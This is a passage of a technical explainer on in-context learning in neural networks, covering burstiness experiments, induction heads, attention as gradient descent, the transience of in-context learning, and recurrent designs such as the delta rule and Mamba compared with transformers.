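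A network can solve a bursty sequence in two ways. If a hook always has the label 17, the network can store that label in its weights (in-weight learning). It can also find the earlier hooks in the sequence and copy their label. Reshuffling the labels, as in the memory-network experiments, rules out in-weight learning. With fixed labels, both strategies gave the right answer in training, so Chan and colleagues needed separate tests to find out which one the transformer had learned.

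| Test | Characters | Labels | Answer in the sequence? | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | two new ones, four drawings each | 0 and 1, reassigned every time | yes | 1/2 |
| In-weight learning | familiar ones | as in training | no | usually 1/1,600 |

In-context learning improved and in-weight learning got worse as the share of bursty sequences rose. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effects, as did increasing it further to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the drawings. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters.

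In-context learning also improved when each character had several possible labels but only one was used within a sequence, a milder form of reshuffling. To the researchers' surprise, using drawings of each character by twenty people instead of a single image helped too. The variation made the task harder overall, but it interfered more with memorising labels than with looking them up in the context.

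Text has similar properties. A rare name tends to recur within the document that mentions it, and a word with several meanings usually keeps one of them throughout a passage. But language models also know a lot of facts that aren't in the prompt, whereas these transformers learned either in context or in their weights. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one network by making some characters much more common than others. The probability of the character with rank x was proportional to

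1/x^α

With α = 0, all 12,800 characters are equally common, so any ten make up 0.08% of draws. With α = 1, the ten most common make up about 29%, and the transformer memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from context. The best value of α could differ for other networks and data. Word frequencies in many languages follow the same formula with α close to 1.

Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with a simple recurrent network or an LSTM of the same depth, layer size and number of parameters. They searched widely for good training settings, but neither network did better than chance at in-context learning. Both were also worse than the transformer at in-weight learning, so a stronger tendency to memorise can't explain the failure.

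Recurrent networks can learn in context, although they failed to in Chan and colleagues' experiment. LSTMs had done so when researchers reshuffled the labels between episodes, which prevented memorisation, and Xie and colleagues' LSTM had done better than transformers on artificial documents. Chan and colleagues matched the networks' parameter counts but not their memory, since the transformer keeps activations for every position and the LSTM has only its hidden state. They left open why the recurrent networks failed. Their experiment shows that a network can learn in context without designed task episodes, and that architecture can matter more when the network could memorise the labels instead.

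### How many tasks training needs

In their Bayesian analysis, Ortega and colleagues took the training tasks as the prior. Real training data contain only some of the tasks that people later give a model, so a perfect Bayesian predictor for those data could do badly on new tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transformers have this weakness.

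They used linear functions with eight inputs and noisy answers. Garg and colleagues had drawn a new function for every training sequence, but Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed set of M functions and reused them. They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One is Bayesian inference that allows only the M training functions. It averages their weight vectors w(i), giving each a share proportional to

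exp(−Σ (y(j) − w(i) · x(j))² / 2σ²), summed over the examples j

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The other predictor is ridge regression, which is Bayes-optimal if the weights can take any value and follow a normal distribution.

Suppose each task is y = wx plus noise with variance 0.25, and training contained only w = −1 and w = 1. A new task with w = 2 produces the example x = 1, y = 2. The predictor restricted to the training tasks settles almost entirely on w = 1 and stays there however many such examples follow. Ridge regression estimates w as 2/1.25 = 1.6 after one example and 8/4.25 = 1.88 after four.

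With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the restricted predictor, so it did well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it outperformed the restricted predictor on new tasks. With 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression, although each training task had appeared about 3,900 times.

More training had opposite effects on either side of a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. From 1,024 tasks up to the threshold, training on more sequences made the transformer more like the restricted predictor. Above the threshold, it made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though the restricted predictor has the lower training loss. The transformer could solve new tasks above the threshold because it did not reach the lowest training loss.

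The network's capacity plays a part, since a smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. But imprecise storage of the tasks does not seem to fully explain the result, because the transformer still did better when Raventós and colleagues blurred the restricted predictor's prior by the amount that worked best on new tasks. Quadrupling the smaller transformer's training time did not move its threshold.

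The threshold rose only in proportion to the number of inputs, from roughly 16,000 tasks with eight inputs to 65,000 with 32. This is encouraging, because the number of clearly different linear functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The result is hard to apply to language models, however, because nobody knows how to divide a text collection into tasks and count them.

### Induction heads

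Researchers knew little about the steps by which recurrent networks learn. Attention is easier to inspect than a hidden state because its weights show which earlier positions the network is using. An attention layer usually contains several attention heads, each of which does its own weighted look-up.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. In the standard form, it relies on a head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, which copies the preceding token into each position. The table shows this for the sequence "red cup blue red".

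| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Matches the current "red"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | nothing | no |
| 2 | cup | red | yes |
| 3 | blue | cup | no |
| 4 | red | blue | no |

At position 4, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "red", and compares it with keys made from the added information. The best match is position 2, so the head reads the token there, "cup", and makes it more likely as the next token. The procedure works for any tokens, including combinations that never occurred in training. The memory network of 2016 solved a similar problem by storing a drawing together with the label that arrived one step later.

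Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose suddenly after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of log loss) to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never developed much in-context learning.

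The change also caused new mistakes. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the change, models were worse at predicting "Potter" there, as expected if they were copying what had followed "Mrs" earlier.

Two things can appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix a position's key with the key of the position before it:

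new k(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j−1)

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 during training. A head can then match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than they had without it.

Olsson and colleagues got their most direct evidence by removing attention heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. The result was less conclusive for small models that also had feedforward layers, and they did not remove heads from their large models.

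"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports suggestive examples, from a model with 13 billion parameters, of induction heads that also matched words by meaning. When a sentence was repeated in another language, one head attended to the corresponding words. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but other mechanisms that combine several layers could have formed at the same time.

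### A gradient step in one attention layer

An induction head copies an earlier answer, while linear regression requires a network to combine several answers into a new one. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can combine answers in this way with one step of gradient descent.

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a model ŷ = wx that starts with w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient step on the summed squared error (halved, as usual) gives

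w = 0 + 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1

so the prediction at x = 3 is 3.0. (Von Oswald and colleagues average over the examples, so their formula needs a rate of 0.2 for the same result.)

Now leave w out and use linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. The keys are the example inputs, 1 and 2. The values are the answers multiplied by the learning rate, 0.2 and 0.4. The query is the new input, 3. The layer multiplies each value by the product of its key and the query and adds up the results:

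0.2 × (1 × 3) + 0.4 × (2 × 3) = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0

The two calculations contain the same products in a different order. Gradient descent adds up the examples to get a weight and then applies it to the new input, whereas attention applies each example to the new input and then adds up the results. The layer's own weights stay fixed and only determine which numbers serve as keys, values and queries.

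The correct answer is 6, so one step isn't enough. The layer therefore also changes the examples, subtracting from each answer what the updated model would predict. The examples become (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer treats these remainders in the same way and adds 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5, for a prediction of 4.5. Two ordinary gradient steps give the same result. (Linear attention can also run as a recurrence, with w as its hidden state.)

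Cotter and Conwell had also put a known learning rule into fixed weights, but von Oswald and colleagues compared their construction with trained weights. They trained a single linear attention layer on random linear functions with ten inputs. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the construction. A layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer and gradient descent made equally large errors. For this small network, the results are evidence about the computation as well as the predictions, which the comparisons of LSTMs with Bayesian agents had not provided.

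The match with gradient descent became less exact in more realistic networks. Trained transformers with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They behaved like a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs to correct for directions in which the loss is steeper. A single softmax attention head could not match gradient descent, but two heads came closer, partly by cancelling the softmax's distortion.

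The construction also needs each token to contain both an input and its answer. When these came in separate tokens, as they do in a prompt, a two-layer transformer seemed to use its first layer to copy neighbouring tokens into one and its second to take one gradient step. Induction heads need a similar copying step. Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimisers, though computing a fixed sum of products is very different from the search through alternatives that Hubinger and colleagues described.

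### What larger networks compute

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied ordinary transformers, with softmax and feedforward layers. They proved that such a network can take gradient steps and can also compute ridge regression exactly by adding one example at a time. For d inputs, the hidden size must grow with d for a gradient step and with d² for the exact method.

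Their trained transformer had 16 layers. On functions with eight inputs and no noise, its predictions matched those of least squares closely, and those of a single gradient step or a single pass through the examples much less closely. The best-fitting method changed with the network's depth and the amount of noise, and large networks came close to Bayesian predictions.

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for the algorithm's intermediate results by probing, which means trying to recover a quantity from a network's activations. They recovered the weights of the linear function from the later layers, along with moment matrices, which are sums of products of the data that the least-squares formula uses. They call this evidence preliminary. As in the LSTM study by Mikulik and colleagues, recovering a quantity doesn't show that the network uses it.

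A year later, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argued that trained transformers don't use gradient descent for this problem. It proposed that they use a second-order method, which also takes account of the curvature of the loss and so needs fewer steps. The deeper networks studied by von Oswald and colleagues also corrected for curvature, which narrows the disagreement. The evidence for plain gradient descent is strongest for a single linear layer.

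### Whether language models run gradient descent

All these regression networks were trained on the same kind of task they were tested on, as was the LSTM of 2001. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that such results provide little evidence about language models. Showing that some weights make a transformer run gradient descent on a given task does not show that training on text produces such weights.

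Researchers compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is a weak objection, because a model could store the same information in a rotated form, which would make the constructed matrices dense without changing the predictions. A stronger objection is that the construction divides by the number of examples but gives the model no way to obtain that number.

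Shen and colleagues also followed GPT-J, an open language model, through part of its training. Its weights kept changing, but its ability to classify news articles from examples stayed nearly the same. In-context learning therefore can't depend on one exact setting of the weights, so a proof that covers only one setting is not enough to explain it.

Shen and colleagues base their main argument on the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever their order. When they gave a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters the same eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed. This rules out an exact match with gradient descent on the full set, but it does not alone rule out a match with methods that process the examples one at a time. It also counts against exact Bayesian inference when the order carries no information.

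In further tests on natural language, in-context learning and actual gradient descent on the same examples changed the model's outputs in different ways. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence of the two remains an open hypothesis.

There is better evidence that language models use induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in three language models while they predicted artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. This extends the causal evidence of 2022 to larger models, but only for sequences in which earlier tokens help to predict later ones, where one would expect induction heads to matter.

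Performance on few-shot prompts may also depend on heads other than induction heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads in GPT-J whose outputs together represent the task, such as turning a singular noun into its plural. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, and some don't behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined language models with up to about 7 billion parameters and found the two kinds of head to be distinct but correlated. Because of this correlation, removing induction heads may also disturb heads that represent the task.

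The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (January 2026) still called the mechanism of in-context learning in large language models an open question. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models much smaller than those now in wide use.

### In-context learning that fades

Researchers working on recurrent networks generally trained a network until it could learn, froze its weights and tested it. They had little reason to worry that further training would remove the ability, because memorising answers doesn't help when each task has reshuffled labels or a new function. If labels stay fixed across tasks, the network can memorise them instead of learning from context, so further training may remove the ability.

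In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on an artificial task that either in-context or in-weight learning could solve. In-context learning appeared first, then disappeared as in-weight learning took over. This happened across a range of model sizes and data sets. The training loss fell throughout, so it did not show that in-context learning was disappearing. In 2022, Chan and colleagues had already seen some of their networks move towards in-weight learning as training continued.

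The regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues show a similar pattern. With fewer training tasks than the threshold, a small transformer first came closer to ridge regression, which works on new tasks, and then moved towards the predictor restricted to the training tasks. The time before this turn grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Above the threshold, the transformer kept approaching ridge regression for as long as the researchers trained it. Whether a general method lasts may therefore depend on how many different tasks the training data contain.

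How soon in-context learning appears also depends on the data. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. If context length does not affect the speed of in-weight learning, a longer context could let in-weight learning progress further before the induction head forms, though they did not test this.

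*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the strategies both compete and cooperate. In its experiments, in-context learning lasted when the final image was identical to one of the labelled images in the sequence. This is compatible with the finding that varied drawings encourage in-context learning. Both changes favour reading the context, because variation across the training data makes a character harder to memorise and an exact match within a sequence makes it easier to look up.

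It is less clear that in-context learning fades in language models. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, the difference in loss between late and early tokens rose suddenly and then stayed roughly constant. GPT-J's few-shot accuracy was also steady over the period Shen and colleagues examined. Text has a long tail of rare words, and a long tail helped in-context and in-weight learning coexist in Chan and colleagues' experiments. Singh and colleagues were more concerned about small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheaper to run, since the extra training could favour in-weight learning.

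## 2021 to 2026: recurrent networks return as in-context learners

The LSTMs that failed to learn in context in Chan and colleagues' experiment had far less memory than the transformer. By then, efforts to reduce the computing resources transformers need had already led other researchers to build recurrent networks with much larger memories.

### Linear attention as a recurrent network

An attention layer keeps a key k(j) and a value v(j) for every position it has read, so its memory and its work per step grow with the length of the text. In linear attention, which has no softmax, the output for a query q(t) is

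y(t) = Σⱼ v(j) (k(j) · q(t)), for j ≤ t

The query is the same in every term. The layer can therefore add up the products of values and keys first and apply the query afterwards:

S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ

y(t) = S(t) q(t)

This is a recurrent network whose hidden state is the matrix S. If keys and values each have 64 numbers, S has 4,096 numbers, however long the text is. Softmax attention can't be regrouped this way because the layer has to take the exponential of each comparison before adding up the results.

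Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) pointed out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that, apart from normalisation, these are the equations of Schmidhuber's fast weights from the early 1990s. The slow weights compute the keys, values and queries from the input, and S holds the fast weights. Katharopoulos and colleagues had published the recurrent form of linear attention in 2020, and Irie and Gershman trace the derivation to a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues. Unlike an LSTM, a linear attention layer can process all positions of a training text in parallel.

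A matrix of fixed size can hold only a limited number of associations. Suppose the layer stores the value 2 under the key (1, 0) and the value 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8). S is then (5, 4), and reading with the key (1, 0) returns 5 instead of 2. Two keys don't interfere if they are at right angles, but if each key has d numbers, at most d keys can all be at right angles to one another.

Schlag and his co-authors tested this limit with keys of 64 numbers and between 20 and 600 random pairs. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, while softmax attention had trouble only above 500. When they mapped the keys to 128, 256 or 384 numbers, the errors began at about that many pairs.

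### Overwriting with the delta rule

Addition has another weakness, which is that it can't replace an old value with a new one. Schlag and colleagues therefore used the delta rule:

v̄(t) = S(t−1)k(t)

S(t) = S(t−1) + β(t)(v(t) − v̄(t))k(t)ᵀ

The layer first reads the value v̄ stored under the new key. It then writes only a fraction β of the difference between the new value and v̄. The slow weights compute β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current input. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) stresses that the update now depends on what the memory already contains.

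Suppose that S holds the value (2, 5) under the key (1, 0), and the new value for this key is (4, 1).

| Rule | Change to the stored value | Value read afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | (4, 1) | (6, 6) |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (2, −4) | (4, 1) |
| Delta rule, β = 0.5 | (1, −2) | (3, 3) |

Anything stored under the key (0, 1) stays as it was. Addition returns a value that the layer never received.

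The update is also a gradient descent step on ½‖v − Sk‖², with β as the learning rate. Researchers built a complete learning rule into the weights of the 1999 networks, but here they specify only the rule's form, and training determines what to store and how strongly to write it.

In one of Schlag and colleagues' tests, each sequence had 40 key-value pairs but only 20 different keys, and the network had to return the latest value for a key. The additive rule failed, although 20 keys were well within the memory's capacity. The delta rule did better than all the alternatives they tried.

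They also trained language models with about 90 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. The table shows results for models that carried their memory, called the state, from one segment of text to the next. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Numbers in the state | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, addition | 0.13 million | above 260 |
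| Linear attention, delta rule | 0.13 million | 29.4 |
| Transformer-XL | 0.13 million | 65.5 |
| Transformer-XL | 1.05 million | 30.1 |
| Transformer-XL | 6.29 million | 25.5 |

Transformer-XL needed about eight times as much memory as the delta rule to come close to its performance, but was clearly better with enough memory. The additive version broke down because it kept adding to its matrix without removing anything. When Schlag and colleagues limited the context to 384 words, the additive version had a perplexity of 33.0, against 31.5 for the delta rule and 29.6 for an ordinary transformer.

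### Forgetting and flipping

Several later recurrent layers are variations on this matrix update. In Irie and Gershman's comparison, RetNet multiplies S by a constant slightly below 1 at every step, so old content fades. Mamba-2 computes this factor from the input, and gated linear attention computes a separate factor for each row of S. Gated DeltaNet combines an input-dependent factor with the delta rule.

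An input-dependent factor is much like the LSTM's forget gate, except that the LSTM's gate also depends on the previous hidden state. Because of that dependence, training has to process the text step by step. Removing it allows parallel training but restricts what the network can compute.

One example is tracking whether a sequence has contained an odd number of ones. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a stored number but can't change its sign. The delta rule can change the sign if β may be as large as 2. With a stored value of 1, a key of 1, a new value of 0 and β = 2, the update gives 1 + 2(0 − 1) = −1. Repeating the update gives 1 again, so the sign records whether the count is odd or even. Irie and Gershman report that networks with only a fading factor fail at this task, while those with the delta rule can solve it.

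### Memory size and the generality of learning

The size of the state may also affect what kind of learning algorithm a network acquires. Kirsch and Schmidhuber had argued that LSTMs tend to memorise training tasks because they have a small state and many weights. Their own network, made of tiny LSTMs with shared parameters, had a large state and few weights.

Each tiny LSTM receives one message from the layer below and another from the layer above. It updates its state and sends messages in both directions. The last layer receives the error of the network's output. All the copies follow the same rule, so the parameters can store almost nothing about a particular pixel or class.

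Kirsch and Schmidhuber first checked that this design could carry out a known algorithm. They trained the shared LSTM to imitate backpropagation, with one number in each state serving as an ordinary weight. They then fixed the parameters, and the network learned to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST just by running. It also learned to classify the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST, although they had trained it only on MNIST.

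They then let meta-training find an algorithm from scratch. The resulting algorithms often learned faster than gradient descent and worked on data sets not used in meta-training. Their analysis suggested that these algorithms quickly associate inputs with labels, which is quite unlike gradient descent. Sharing the parameters both reverses the imbalance and forces every part of the network to follow one rule, so either change could explain why the algorithms worked on new data sets.

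In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) dropped the sharing and relied on many tasks instead. They made each task from MNIST by multiplying all the images by one random matrix and reassigning the labels. Because the matrix scrambles every image in a task the same way, a network can still learn the classes but can't recognise digits by their usual shape. As in 2001, the network received delayed targets.

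The transformer's behaviour depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, it memorised them and gained nothing from the examples in a sequence. With more tasks, it improved within a sequence, but only on tasks from training. With about 8,192 or more, it could learn new tasks, including ones made from other data sets. Raventós and colleagues found a similar change in linear regression.

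The table shows the percentage of correct answers after 99 labelled examples, with meta-training on MNIST. Every data set has ten classes, so guessing gives 10%. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 |
| Tiny shared LSTMs | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 |
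| Ordinary LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 |
| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 |

The LSTM had 256 units, so its hidden and cell states together held 512 numbers. At its default settings, the transformer had four layers, each of which stored 256 numbers for the keys and 256 for the values at each position. After 100 examples, it had stored 204,800 numbers.

To test whether memory explained the difference, Kirsch and his co-authors varied the state size within several architectures. Networks with similar state sizes performed about equally well, even when their parameter counts were very different. State size was therefore a much better predictor of how well a network learned than parameter count.

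This makes limited memory a plausible reason for the failure of Chan and colleagues' LSTMs. It may not be the only one, because Kirsch and colleagues also found larger LSTMs harder to train. The transformer was hard to train too. In one experiment its loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps, then suddenly dropped. A little memorisation seems to have helped the network get started, because keeping the labels fixed in part of each training batch removed the delay. The network still went on to learn in context.

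### Mamba against the transformer

Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, compared transformers with state-space models, which are recurrent networks with a linear update:

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

In the older model S4, the matrices A, B and C are the same at every step, but in Mamba they depend on the input, so the network can keep information selectively. Park and colleagues trained each model from scratch on one family of tasks at a time, as Garg and colleagues had done with transformers. They gave the models roughly equal numbers of parameters and compared them at equal training computation.

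| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear regression with 20 inputs | about equal |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | transformer better |
| Regression, 90% of examples replaced by one fixed dummy | Mamba better |
| Regression, half of the examples replaced by varying dummies | transformer better |
| Product of two unknown inputs out of ten | Mamba succeeds, transformer guesses |
| Recall from 32 random key–value pairs | transformer succeeds, Mamba fails |

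Much of this pattern makes sense given how much each task requires a network to remember. For linear regression with 20 inputs, least squares needs only two sums over the examples, Σ x xᵀ and Σ y x, which together contain 230 different numbers whether there are 40 examples or 4,000. In the product task, each input is 1 or −1 and there are 45 possible pairs of inputs, so a network only has to record which pairs still fit the examples. Recall has no such summary because the keys and values are random. Doubling the number of key-value pairs from 32 to 64 doubles the information, so a state of fixed size must lose some of it once there are enough pairs.

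A two-layer Mamba network solved the product task, while a transformer did no better than guessing, even with 24 layers and a million training steps. Memory can't explain the transformer's failure. A version of Mamba with fixed matrices also solved the task, so the network didn't need to choose what to keep. Park and colleagues suspect that step-by-step processing, or the short convolution at the start of each Mamba block, makes the solution easier to learn.

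They also built hybrids that alternate attention with Mamba blocks. Their preferred version, MambaFormer, begins with a Mamba block and can learn both the product task and recall. SNAIL had combined attention with convolutions for a similar reason.

### Two artificial languages

The same study included LSTMs in two tests on artificial languages. The first used documents like those of Xie and colleagues, which come from only five concepts. The second used RegBench, a benchmark from *In-Context Language Learning* (2024). Each RegBench problem uses a random automaton, a small machine that emits a symbol each time it moves between states. The model reads several strings generated by the automaton and has to predict symbols that the automaton could produce next. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

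| Model | Five concepts | RegBench, 15 training passes | RegBench, 120 training passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 96.4 | 51.0 | 73.5 |
| Mamba | 87.1 | 69.4 | 87.8 |
| Transformer | 84.2 | 92.6 | 98.9 |
| MambaFormer | 79.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The LSTM did best on the first test and worst on the second. The number of possible tasks probably explains most of this reversal. The first test has five concepts, so the weights can store all of them, and the hidden state only has to record which one applies. In the second, each new automaton has its own rules, which the network must infer from the strings and keep in its state. Apart from the LSTM's lead, the differences on the first test are within the margin of error.

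*In-Context Language Learning* also examined how transformers solve such problems. Their predictions resembled those of an n-gram model, which counts what followed earlier occurrences of the last few symbols. The transformers had developed attention heads for this, which extend induction heads by matching several preceding tokens instead of one. Building such heads into recurrent networks improved their results. On ordinary text, adding them lowered perplexity by up to 6.7%, and transformers benefited too.

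This is good evidence that the recurrent networks lacked a way to look up exact earlier passages. Park and colleagues found a similar result in the recall task, where replacing the middle of a Mamba network with a single attention layer greatly improved performance. But their models were small and trained on artificial data, and they caution that the comparison could give different results for large language models.

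### Layers that solve an explicit problem

The matrix layers also differ in the objective that each update lowers. For the additive rule, Irie and Gershman give −v · (Sk), which a larger S can always lower further, so storing the same pair twice doubles the stored value. The delta rule lowers the squared error ½‖v − Sk‖², which is already zero when the pair is stored correctly. A fading factor corresponds to an added penalty on the size of S.

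Once the objective is explicit, a layer can take more than one small step towards it. MesaNet and Titans specify an objective for the memory and use an explicit optimiser that searches for the memory that best meets it. Related designs are called test-time training because part of the model keeps training while the model is in use.

The two examples from the previous section, (1, 2) and (2, 4), show what more optimisation can achieve. With β = 0.1, the delta rule moves S from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.92, so it predicts 2.76 for an input of 3. The correct answer is 6. A layer could instead minimise the squared error over both examples, with a small penalty on the size of S:

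½ Σ (v(j) − S k(j))² + ½ · 0.1 · S²

The solution is S = (1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/(1² + 2² + 0.1) = 1.96, which gives a prediction of 5.88. The layer can store the sums in this formula instead of the examples. These sums have a fixed size, so the layer is still a recurrent network, though solving for S takes more computation than a single update.

Irie and Gershman call this mesa-optimisation, and a layer that explicitly minimises an objective fits the definition of Hubinger and colleagues better than most trained networks do. But the designers chose this layer's objective and optimiser, and Hubinger and colleagues worried mainly about cases where the designers had not chosen them.

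Recent recurrent models, including MesaNet and Gated DeltaNet, compete with transformers on average across many language tasks, according to Irie and Gershman. Transformers are still far better at retrieving exact details from the context. Better optimisation alone is unlikely to close this gap, because a fixed-size memory can't hold an unlimited number of unrelated facts, however well the network uses it. Many designers therefore combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention.
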